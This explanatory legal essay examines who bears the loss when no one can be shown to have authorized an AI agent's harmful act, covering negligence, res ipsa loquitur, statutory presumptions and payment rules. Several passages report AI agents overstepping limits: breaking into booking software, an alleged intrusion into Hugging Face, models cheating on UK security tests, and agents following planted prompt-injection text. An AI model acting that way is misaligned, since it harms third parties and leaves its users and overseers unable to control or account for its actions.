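# Who pays when no one can be shown to have authorized an AI agent's harmful act

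## Why authorization can be impossible to prove, and what then has to be decided

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. Businesses and individuals use agents to order goods, book travel, move money and write software. When an agent causes harm, a court can quickly decide which person or company is liable if somebody told the agent to do what it did. Often the evidence doesn't show that anybody did, but the court still has to rule for one side. It then applies a default liability rule, which determines who bears a loss when the evidence doesn't settle whether anyone authorized the act.

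American and European law have several rules that could decide who pays when authorization can't be proved. Some fill the gap in the proof by letting a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident, or presume a fact until the other side disproves it. Others make the proof unnecessary. They can hold a business liable for its agent as it would be for an employee, make it pay for the harm however careful it was, or divide the cost across its industry. Which rule fits depends partly on why the proof is missing and on what the victim would otherwise have had to show.

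### The parties and the ordinary claim

A typical agent involves three parties. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model the agent runs on. The deployer is the business that builds or runs the agent and gives it tools, accounts and permissions. The user is the person who gives the agent a task. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and there can be more than three parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model as another party that could be responsible.

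A victim will usually sue in negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claim has four elements. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care; the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person would have done; the breach caused the harm; and the harm is damage of a kind the law compensates. The victim has to prove each element on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. (American courts call this standard the preponderance of the evidence.)

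Breach is likely to be the hardest element to prove in cases involving AI agents. Axios, drawing on an interview with the law professor Ryan Calo, reports that plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms about reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. Without settled norms, a victim can't easily show that the company did less than a careful one would have done.

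Proof of authorization avoids much of the argument over carelessness. If a manager at the deployer told the agent to delete another company's files, the deletion is in substance the manager's own act, and nobody needs to debate testing standards. Without such proof, the victim may still win by showing that the deployer was careless, for example in giving the agent an account that could delete files. But the victim then has to identify the careless step and show that it caused the harm, usually from records that somebody else keeps.

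### What counts as authorization

Authorization here means a person's express or implied permission for the AI agent to do the act. The concept comes from agency law, the rules on when one party (the principal) is bound by what another (the agent) does on its behalf. These rules fit software awkwardly because the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, requires the agent to consent to the relationship, and no court treats an AI system as a person able to consent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask instead whether the human or company that deployed the system authorized the conduct.

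Actual authority exists when the principal has communicated to the agent that it may act. The communication can be express, as with a typed command or a permission switched on in the settings, or implied by the nature of the task or by past dealings. For example, a user who has repeatedly let an agent do the same kind of thing without stepping in may have authorized it to continue. Much of the trouble with agents starts because technical ability is easy to confuse with legal permission. If an agent's account can delete an order history, the parties will dispute whether the deployer permitted the agent to delete one by giving it that ability.

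Apparent authority arises when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act. A seller who accepts an order from a company's purchasing agent can invoke it. It is much less useful to someone whose files an agent deletes, because that person never relied on any appearance of authority. Under ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act, such as a bargain purchase, may be treated as having authorized it after the fact. Destructive acts seldom produce a benefit to accept.

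A principal can also have to pay on grounds outside these doctrines. Vicarious liability, for example, can make an employer liable even for some acts it has forbidden, because this liability rests on the employment relationship and not on permission for the act.

### The system owner's separate permission

An agent may have its user's full permission and still lack the permission of whoever owns the system it enters. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, at least initially depended on that difference. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon.com inside a user's password-protected account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to interact with the store. Amazon sued in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal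 district judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is pending. She found that Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, because Amazon had not agreed to the assistant's entry, even though the users had.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, vacated that order, and on September 10 it turned down a further request from Amazon, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The court based its reasoning on how the product works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Only the user's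 computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", a phrase that McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes from the opinion.

In reversing, the judges held that Perplexity was probably not the one who had entered. They did not hold that a user's permission overrides the owner's. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users' access by contract. Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of September 21 that relies on it. Cooley adds that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company's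 servers communicate directly with the website, could still lead to liability under the hacking statutes.

The owner's refusal proves that the entry was unwelcome, but not who is responsible for it. Eric Goldman, who runs the law blog that published McCarthy's analysis, asked there what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If the users are the ones who entered, Amazon might have claims against them, and they could incur serious liability without realizing it.

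### Five ways the proof fails

Sometimes authorization can't be proved because no one told the agent to do the harmful act. An agent with a goal picks its own steps, and the harmful step may be one that no person considered. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a white paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford fellow John Nay, who use the gap between what a human directed and what the system did as one sign of the system's autonomy. Better records don't help the victim in such a case, because even a complete log would contain no instruction to take the harmful step.

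An ambiguous instruction causes a different problem, because people can read it and still disagree about what it permitted. Axios reports that a user in Australia left it to an AI agent to get them a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took the place from someone who had reserved it. "Get me in" might mean "join the waiting list and keep checking" or "do whatever it takes", though few users would admit in court that they meant the second. If the user learned how the agent had got the place and went to the class anyway, one could also argue that the user ratified what it did.

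Authorization can also be impossible to prove because records are missing. An agent's log contains only what someone configured it to record, and it lasts only as long as someone chose to keep it. Lee and colleagues advise companies to preserve evidence of permissions, approval gates and the configuration in place when the agent acted, because a company may need those records to demonstrate the controls it claims to have had. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Private victims don't hold the logs, and they seldom have as much leverage to get them preserved immediately after an incident.

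Outsiders can also plant instructions in the emails, web pages and invoices that an agent reads as it works, and the agent can mistake them for orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The person who planted the instructions wanted the harm, but is not the developer, deployer or user, and is probably out of reach of any lawsuit. Lee and colleagues say that evidence that another actor altered or misused the system can help a defendant. The victim will answer that a careful deployer would have expected prompt injection and limited what the agent could do after reading a stranger's document, which makes the dispute one about reasonable care again.

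Finally, the victim may be unable to trace the agent to anyone. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) recounts Amazon's allegation that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a human customer's. Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text by which a program identifies itself to a website. Amazon makes a similar complaint about Muse, the Meta assistant it blocked in September 2026. Amazon knew which company to sue in both disputes, but someone harmed by an agent that runs on a freely downloadable model, on a server rented under a false name, may be unable to identify a defendant. In that case, shifting the burden of proof would not help the victim.

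### What AB 316 and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* settle

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm, even when there is a gap in the evidence. This rule, which covers deployers as well as developers and users, comes from Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The bar is in subdivision (b), in the text at FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The definition of artificial intelligence, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which plainly includes a purchasing agent.

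The statute is narrower than it may seem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant winning with the argument, and notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about the AI system. Senate floor amendments of September 2, 2025, recorded in the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, clarified that subdivision (c) lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, meaning their share of the blame. So defendants can still blame other parties rather than the AI itself. A developer can argue that the deployer gave the agent far too much access, the deployer can argue that the model was faulty, and both can argue that the user's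 request was reckless.

The best-known case on this point is Canadian and involved a chatbot, not an agent with its own accounts. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy excluded requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of the website. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

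*Moffatt* was an easy case on the points that matter here. Moffatt had a screenshot, so nobody disputed what the chatbot had told them. Air Canada was the only defendant, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether a software supplier should also pay. Rivers held the airline liable because it had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, which is ordinary negligence rather than automatic liability.

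One part of the decision does deal with missing proof. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the airline held back the evidence because it would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. Such an inference works against a party that probably has the evidence and can't explain its absence. It is weaker against a deployer whose log was lost for an innocent reason, and it doesn't help where no one ever gave an instruction that a log could have recorded.

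It is therefore still unclear which human party pays. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported in October that few precedents establish who is liable for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Eastland also reported that both the developer and the end user shape what a model does.

### The erased-records case

An invented example lets us compare the rules on the same facts. A deployer runs a purchasing agent on a developer's model, and a user gives the agent a routine task. While doing it, the agent enters a supplier's computer system and erases records worth $1,000,000. Part of the agent's log is missing, and nobody finds an instruction to erase anything. The yearly chance of such harm is 2% if no party takes precautions and 0.2% if all of them do.

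The supplier can prove its damage, and suppose it can also trace the deletion to the agent. It may still be unable to prove who authorized the deletion, because the gap in the log is consistent with several explanations. For illustration, suppose the surviving evidence makes it 40% likely that the user asked for the deletion, 30% likely that someone at the deployer did, and 30% likely that the agent acted unprompted or on text planted by an outsider. No explanation is more than 50% likely, so a claim based on authorization fails against both the user and the deployer, even though it is 70% likely that one of them gave the order. The supplier can claim negligence instead, but it then has to show which precaution was missing, who was responsible for it, and that it would probably have prevented the deletion, and the only evidence of this may also have been in the missing part of the log.

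If the supplier fails there as well, it bears the whole million. This outcome is itself the product of a default liability rule, under which the victim bears the loss unless it can prove a case against a particular party. Any replacement rule has to settle which facts the supplier must still prove, whether a defendant can avoid liability by showing that it was careful, and how the developer, deployer and user divide the loss if more than one of them is liable.

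The choice of who pays also affects how often such losses happen. With no precautions, the expected loss is 2% of $1,000,000, or $20,000 a year. If everyone takes precautions, it falls to $2,000, so the precautions are worth taking if they cost less than $18,000 a year in total. If the developer, deployer and user expect the supplier to bear the loss, they have little financial reason to pay for precautions unless a contract or their reputation gives them one.

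## Res ipsa loquitur: inferring negligence from the accident itself

A court can sometimes find a defendant negligent without knowing what the defendant did wrong. Some kinds of accident usually result from carelessness, so the accident itself is evidence that somebody was careless. Lawyers call the rule that permits this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It could help the victim of an AI agent who can't tell who authorized the harmful act or which safeguard was missing.

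### From a flour barrel to the Third Restatement

The phrase comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863. A barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a man walking past. The defendant argued there could be no liability without direct evidence of what had gone wrong. Chief Baron Pollock disagreed, writing that "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence" (quoted in Casey, *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, 2019).

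Two years later another English court decided a case about a sack of sugar that fell from a hoist, and its judgment became the classic statement of the rule. Bartlett (2024), in *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning*, uses it to ask whether the rule could help patients harmed by medical AI. American courts traditionally apply the rule only if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen unless someone is negligent, the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused it, and the victim didn't contribute to it.

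The exclusive control requirement fits AI agents poorly. The developer controls the model, the deployer controls the permissions and the user controls the task, so each could defeat the claim by pointing to the other two. William Prosser, a leading scholar of tort law, criticized the requirement's wording long before AI agents existed. He observed that a driver controls a car when its axle snaps, yet the evidence points to whoever supplied the car.

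The Restatement (Second) of Torts requires only that the evidence sufficiently eliminate other responsible causes. Section 17 of the Restatement (Third) drops control as a fixed requirement. It permits an inference of negligence when an accident is of a type that ordinarily results from the negligence of a class of actors, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class. Control is still useful evidence of which class that is. The victim must still connect the negligence to a particular defendant because, as Prosser insisted, it is never enough to prove that someone unidentified was careless.

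### What a successful plea does in court

In most American states the judge lets the case go to the jury, which may infer negligence but doesn't have to. Casey notes that a few states go further and create a rebuttable presumption, and that South Carolina doesn't recognize the rule at all. California's Evidence Code takes a middle course. A defendant who produces no evidence of having been careful loses, but once the defendant produces some, the presumption falls away and the jury simply weighs the inference against it. (Statutes can also presume fault or defect without any reasoning from the type of accident.)

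English judges treat the rule as a guide to reasoning and say it does not shift the burden of proof. German courts have a comparable device, *Anscheinsbeweis*. Bartlett describes it as a rule that certain circumstances can support a presumption that an event occurred, even without direct evidence.

Even the weaker, permissive version of the rule gives a defendant a reason to explain its controls. Without the rule, a deployer could say nothing about them and ask the judge to dismiss the claim for lack of evidence. A deployer that stays silent under the rule risks the jury inferring carelessness. Casey therefore describes the rule as "information-forcing" in accidents whose cause is a mystery.

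### Several defendants who each controlled a part

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a whole group. Joseph Ybarra went into hospital to have his appendix removed and woke up with a pain near his right shoulder, which later developed into paralysis and muscle wasting. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or how. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the instruments that might have injured it, could be called on to explain their conduct. At the new trial, the staff who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found against all the defendants anyway, and an appeals court upheld the result.

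A business whose records an agent has erased knows about as much as Ybarra did about what went wrong. But the court also relied on the fact that the doctors and nurses had taken him into their care, and that most of them had worked around him together, where they might have seen one another's mistakes. The developer of an AI agent may never have heard of the deployer, the user may have only accepted standard terms, and none of them had undertaken to look after the victim. Calling on all three to explain won't produce much if two of them really don't know what happened.

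*Anderson v. Somberg*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1975, is a closer match. The tip of a surgical instrument broke off in a patient's spine, and the patient sued the surgeon, the hospital, the distributor and the manufacturer. Although these defendants belonged to a supply chain rather than a single medical team, the court ordered a new trial at which the jury would have to find at least one of them liable.

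Few courts elsewhere have gone as far as *Ybarra*, and its reasoning depends on every likely culprit being a defendant. With an AI agent, the culprit may be an outsider who planted instructions in a document, or there may be no culprit. *Ybarra* fits best where the developer and deployer built the agent together and share its logs, and it hardly fits a user who typed an ordinary request.

### When the inference is justified

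Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when an accident really does make carelessness more likely than not. Take 100,000 deployments of a similar agent, 10% of them careless. Suppose that a careless deployment has a 2% chance of causing a certain kind of harm in a year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The 10,000 careless deployments then cause harm in 200 cases and the 90,000 careful ones in 180. Of the 380 harmful deployments, 200 were careless, which is about 53%. As a formula:

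P(careless | harm) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.002) ≈ 0.53

That just meets the victim's burden of showing that negligence is more likely than not. If careful deployments instead cause harm at a rate of 0.5%, they produce 450 harmful cases rather than 180, and the chance that a given case involved carelessness drops to 200 in 650, or about 31%. The victim can no longer meet the burden once the harm rate for careful deployments reaches about 0.22%, barely above the 0.2% in the first calculation.

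The share of careless deployments matters as well. All the rows below assume that careless deployments cause harm at 2%.

| Share of deployments that are careless | Harm rate of careful deployments | Chance that a harmful deployment was careless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 71% |

Oddly, this means the inference gets weaker as an industry gets more careful. If the careless share falls from 10% to 5%, a victim with the same evidence goes from winning to losing.

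The traditional wording of the rule makes this mistake easy. Most of the harmful deployments were careful ones, because there are so many more careful deployments. But careful deployments cause harm only 0.5% of the time, so it's also true that such accidents "ordinarily" don't happen without negligence. The Third Restatement's wording is better on this point because it focuses on what usually causes accidents of this type once they have happened.

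### How often agents misbehave despite care

Nobody has measured how often carefully run agents cause harm, but tests give some idea of how readily the underlying models break rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated on a set of cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute counts going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit as cheating, and it did not specifically prompt any model to cheat.

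A defendant can use such results to argue that agents break rules even when nobody has been careless. The victim can also use test results against a deployer that picked a poor model. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of test runs and another in 50%. Trusting the second model with a company's accounts when the first was available may itself be negligent.

Cheating rates from tests can't be used directly in the Bayes calculation, though. They measure cheating per run, most of which would harm nobody, while the harm rates above are per year of deployment. Test scenarios also aren't a random sample of agents' routine purchasing or booking. And the rates don't compare deployers that limit permissions and require approvals with deployers that don't, which is the comparison the inference depends on.

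Tests can also undercount. The AI Security Institute treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor reviewing the runs may miss some instances. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from the field in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, but nobody can calculate a rate from these without knowing how many deployments they came from.

Judges have usually relied on common experience, such as experience with barrels, to decide what "ordinarily" happens. There is much less experience with AI. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) finds that AI standards are emerging before stable engineering norms or accumulated accident experience exist. Expert witnesses will therefore have to argue about base rates that neither side knows. A deployer is unlikely to settle the dispute by producing a certificate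 of compliance with a standard, because compliance was almost never conclusive in the reported cases the paper surveys.

Hawthorne raises a more basic objection in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, writing that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, AI companies and users have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework at all. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, likewise holds that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate.

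Such a residual risk raises the number of accidents among careful deployers, which weakens the inference of negligence against all deployers. It also means that some victims are harmed by a deployer who really was careful. They recover nothing in negligence even if every fact comes to light, because res ipsa loquitur only makes up for missing evidence of fault, and in these cases there was no fault.

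### Casey's robots and Bartlett's hospitals

Casey thinks res ipsa loquitur can handle most accidents involving robots, and has some data to support this. Between 2014 and September 2018, manufacturers reported at least 120 accidents involving autonomous vehicles in California, 86 of them with the vehicle in autonomous mode. The authorities assigned blame every time without reading the source code, by reconstructing what had happened from the vehicles' sensor records and drawing inferences from that. Casey compares the opaque software to the warehouse in *Byrne*, since nobody needs to see inside either one to judge what came out of it.

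When the records don't show the cause, Casey would let the victim's case go ahead against the manufacturer, which could then produce evidence to clear itself. If it couldn't, the loss would fall on a company with the money and expertise to deal with it.

The evidence from cars is weaker support for applying res ipsa loquitur to AI agents than it looks. As Casey acknowledges, nobody formally applied the doctrine in those California accidents. The automated system was at fault in only two of the 86, so the records mostly show that good data can establish that a machine was not at fault. Traffic also has settled rules about who should have given way, and a car's cameras and radar record the scene independently of its software's computations.

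An agent's log may contain little more than its commands and its own explanations, and the explanations aren't reliable. The Next Web reports that when the models in the British tests were asked afterwards about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Casey also warns against comparing robots with people too readily. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night, and the local police chief initially cleared the company because no human driver could have reacted in time. But the car had sensors that don't depend on visible light, and investigators later blamed Uber.

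Comparing AI agents to human clerks can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the inference of negligence seem stronger than it is. A clerk who wiped a supplier's records would almost certainly have been careless or malicious, but an agent may do the same thing despite reasonable precautions, for reasons that would never occur to a clerk.

Bartlett, writing about English hospitals, finds the rule attractive for much the same reason as Casey. A patient misdiagnosed by an AI system can point to the misdiagnosis without having to identify the fault in a model that even its makers can't fully explain. Bartlett would treat the hospital as being in control because it chose the system and can switch it off.

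Bartlett's doubts concern how judges will use the rule. It mainly gives them discretion, which English judges have used unevenly. They grew reluctant to apply the rule in medical cases, partly because operations can go wrong without anyone being negligent. More recently they have sometimes reached the same result while denying that they were using the rule. In *Thomas v. Curley*, for example, a patient suffered a bile duct injury nowhere near the site of an operation that the surgeons had described as uncomplicated. The Court of Appeal said that this called for an explanation, but that its approach had nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur.

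Bartlett fears that courts will reserve the inference for errors that look indefensible and leave other claimants without a remedy. The hospital and the developer might also each successfully deny having had sole control. A defendant can win without explaining the accident if it shows that it used all reasonable care. These are serious problems for a default rule, because the parties can't predict who will bear the loss. Different judges could reach opposite results in cases with the same accident and the same gap in the evidence.

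### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Product liability law has a version of this rule, often called the malfunction doctrine, in which the victim asks the court to infer that the product was defective rather than that a person was careless. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect that existed when the product was sold or distributed. The victim doesn't have to identify the defect. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the driver can rely on the failure itself as evidence of a defect.

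The timing requirement is hard to apply to AI agents because the developer supplies a model and the deployer then adds instructions, tools and accounts, any of which could explain the harmful act. The longer the agent has been in use and the more the deployer has changed, the harder it is to trace a malfunction to the model as supplied. It is easiest when an agent does something destructive on its first day with the developer's default settings.

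The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would write this inference into federal law for AI products. Section 101(b)(3) repeats the Restatement's two conditions almost word for word and would let a court infer that a defect caused the harm "without proof of a specific defect". Two of the bill's definitions make the clause more useful against AI agents. "Harm" includes financial injury, and "design" includes unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the product, so a developer would have trouble arguing that a surprising act was unrelated to the design.

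The clause applies to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, but it expressly permits an inference only about defect and causation, not about whether the developer was careless. A court could read that further inference into the clause, since a dangerous defect is some evidence of careless design, or it could require separate proof of carelessness. The bill's strict liability claim doesn't require carelessness, but the inference clause doesn't mention that claim.

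### The rule applied to the erased records

In the erased-records case, part of the purchasing agent's log is missing and no explanation of the deletion is more than 40% likely. The user may have asked for it, the agent may have acted unprompted, or the agent may have followed text planted by an outsider. Res ipsa loquitur makes that uncertainty less important, at least against the deployer, because in all three situations the supplier can argue that a careful deployer wouldn't have let a purchasing agent delete anything.

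The supplier may first have to show that negligence law covers its loss. Section 17 is in the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, and courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. The deployer will also argue that the supplier contributed to the accident by allowing a customer's account to erase records.

If the supplier gets past these points, the yearly harm rates from the first Bayes calculation apply here too. If 10% of comparable deployments are careless, the chance that this one was careless is 53%. If careless deployers also lose their logs three times as often as careful ones, the missing log raises that chance to about 77%. Proof of an innocent cause, such as a fire at the deployer's data center, would bring it back down.

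Those figures apply only if any carelessness was the deployer's. If it was equally likely to have been the developer's, the original 53% splits into about 26% for each, and the supplier can't meet the required standard against either. The supplier would then need a court willing to extend *Ybarra* to companies whose only connection is a supply contract. It could also try the malfunction doctrine against the developer, but the missing part of the log may be the only evidence that could distinguish a flaw in the model from a bad permission setting. The inference would probably fail against the user, who gave the agent a routine task and controlled little else.

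If juries found against the deployer on the strength of the 53% in every case like this one, 47 of every 100 deployers that paid would have been careful. If careful deployments caused harm at 0.5% instead, the probability that the deployer had been careless would be only 31%, and a jury that relied on that figure would never infer negligence. The supplier would then bear the million-dollar loss every time, even when the deployer had been careless.

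## Presumptions that an act was authorized: cars, bank transfers and electronic agents

A court that infers negligence from an accident needs some idea of how often careful people have the same accident, and nobody has that figure for AI agents. A statutory presumption avoids this problem because the legislature decides in advance which side must prove that someone had permission, or lacked it, and that side loses if it can't. Laws on cars, bank transfers and automated contracts have worked this way for decades.

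### Cars and their owners

Section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law makes a car's owner liable for injuries caused by the negligence of anyone who drives it with the owner's permission, "express or implied" (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*). The injured person has to prove that the defendant owned the car, that the driver was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. Courts presume permission, so the owner pays if nobody proves anything about it. According to a Second Circuit opinion on FindLaw, the presumption lasts until "substantial evidence" rebuts it. Proof that the driver stole the car can be enough.

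An owner's denial that the driver had permission often isn't enough. New York Appellate Digest's *Evidence the Son Was Driving His Father's Car Without His Father's Permission* (2017) summarizes a case in which a son drove his father's car through a house, causing nearly $190,000 in damage. The father and son said there had been no permission, but an appeals court found their evidence too weak to end the case before trial. New York Appellate Digest's *Presumption Vehicle Was Being Driven with the Owner's Consent* (2015) reports that two years earlier the same court refused to accept the word of an owner and her daughter, calling the daughter an interested witness. Owners and drivers are often relatives or friends, who can easily agree on a story that a stranger can't check.

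Small facts can then matter a lot. Smith Gambrell Russell's *Was Father Liable For Injury to Third Party?* describes a dispute in which a father and son both denied that the son had permission to take the car, but disagreed about where the keys had been. Their opponent also pointed out that the father had never filed charges against his son for taking it.

The presumption is only that the owner let the driver use the car, not that the owner told the driver to run a red light. The owner is liable for the resulting harm because section 388 also makes owners answer for their drivers' negligence. Since 2005, the federal Graves Amendment has exempted car rental companies from this liability if they were not themselves at fault. A developer that rents out access to a model could argue for similar treatment.

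### Consumer transfers in the United States

If a customer denies having authorized a transfer, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 requires the bank to prove that it was authorized (text available from GovInfo). If the bank can't, it must prove certain other conditions before it can charge the customer even a small part of the loss.

A customer's liability for unauthorized transfers rises in steps under Regulation E (eCFR), which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50, and one who reports later owes at most $500. The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes a further tier with no upper limit. Customers who leave an unauthorized transfer on a bank statement unreported for more than 60 days are liable for later transfers that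 a timely report would have prevented.

Suppose a thief takes $100 in the first two business days after the customer notices that the card is gone, and another $600 after that but before the customer reports it. The customer would owe $650 ($50 for the first two days plus the $600), but liability is capped at $500, so the bank bears the other $200. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

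Under the Federal Reserve's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* text, a transfer is not unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If you lend a friend your card to withdraw $50 and the friend takes $800, you bear the whole $800.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls it "largely settled" that users who give their login to a person or an AI system are responsible for whatever happens next. The exceptions are when the user had told the bank that the access was revoked, or when the bank broke its own security procedures. Credit card users have a little more protection. A card payment counts as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the cardholder can still dispute charges for goods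 that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed.

"Largely settled" seems too strong, because the Consumer Bankers Association finds it uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), the lawyer John Lande takes nearly the opposite view from Goodwin and warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay.

Part of the difficulty is the meaning of "person". FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes that an unauthorized transfer is one initiated by a person other than the consumer. A bank can argue that an AI agent isn't a person, so the customer made the transfer with a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about Perplexity's shopping assistant. But the exclusion for people who received the card or code also uses the word "person", so the customer can answer that it doesn't cover software. The bank can then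 reply that the company running the software is a person and received the password.

Planted instructions make it even harder to decide whether a transfer was authorized. A transfer counts as unauthorized if a thief got the customer's code by fraud or robbery. In a prompt injection, the stranger who planted the instructions may never see the code, because the agent already has it and makes the transfer. The customer's best argument is that the stranger initiated the transfer through the agent and that the customer never gave the stranger access.

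### What banks and officials say about agents' payments

Banks have started to set their own rules for requests made through AI agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026) reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective November 24, Wells Fargo warns customers that requests submitted through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

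Colliander (2026) explains in *Bankerna* that Wells Fargo's full terms go further, making customers responsible even when the agent exceeds its mandate. Customers must also withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and revoke access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the agent carries on even though the customer can prove they told it to stop.

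JPMorgan Chase customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts bear all the losses. The same is true at Citi, even if someone hacks the tool, but Citi's new terms don't apply to the bank's own agents.

These clauses may have less legal effect than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it, and Colliander notes that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan limit their terms to what the law allows. No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair.

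American officials have not yet settled on a position. The payments company Chargeflow (2026) found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at an industry conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. It adds that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

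American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by AI agents registered on its network, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. A card network can more easily afford to cover these purchases when it decides which agents may register.

### Consumer transfers in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) also puts the initial burden of proof on the bank. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove authorization. If the bank can't prove its case, it normally has to refund the payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if the card or login was lost or stolen.

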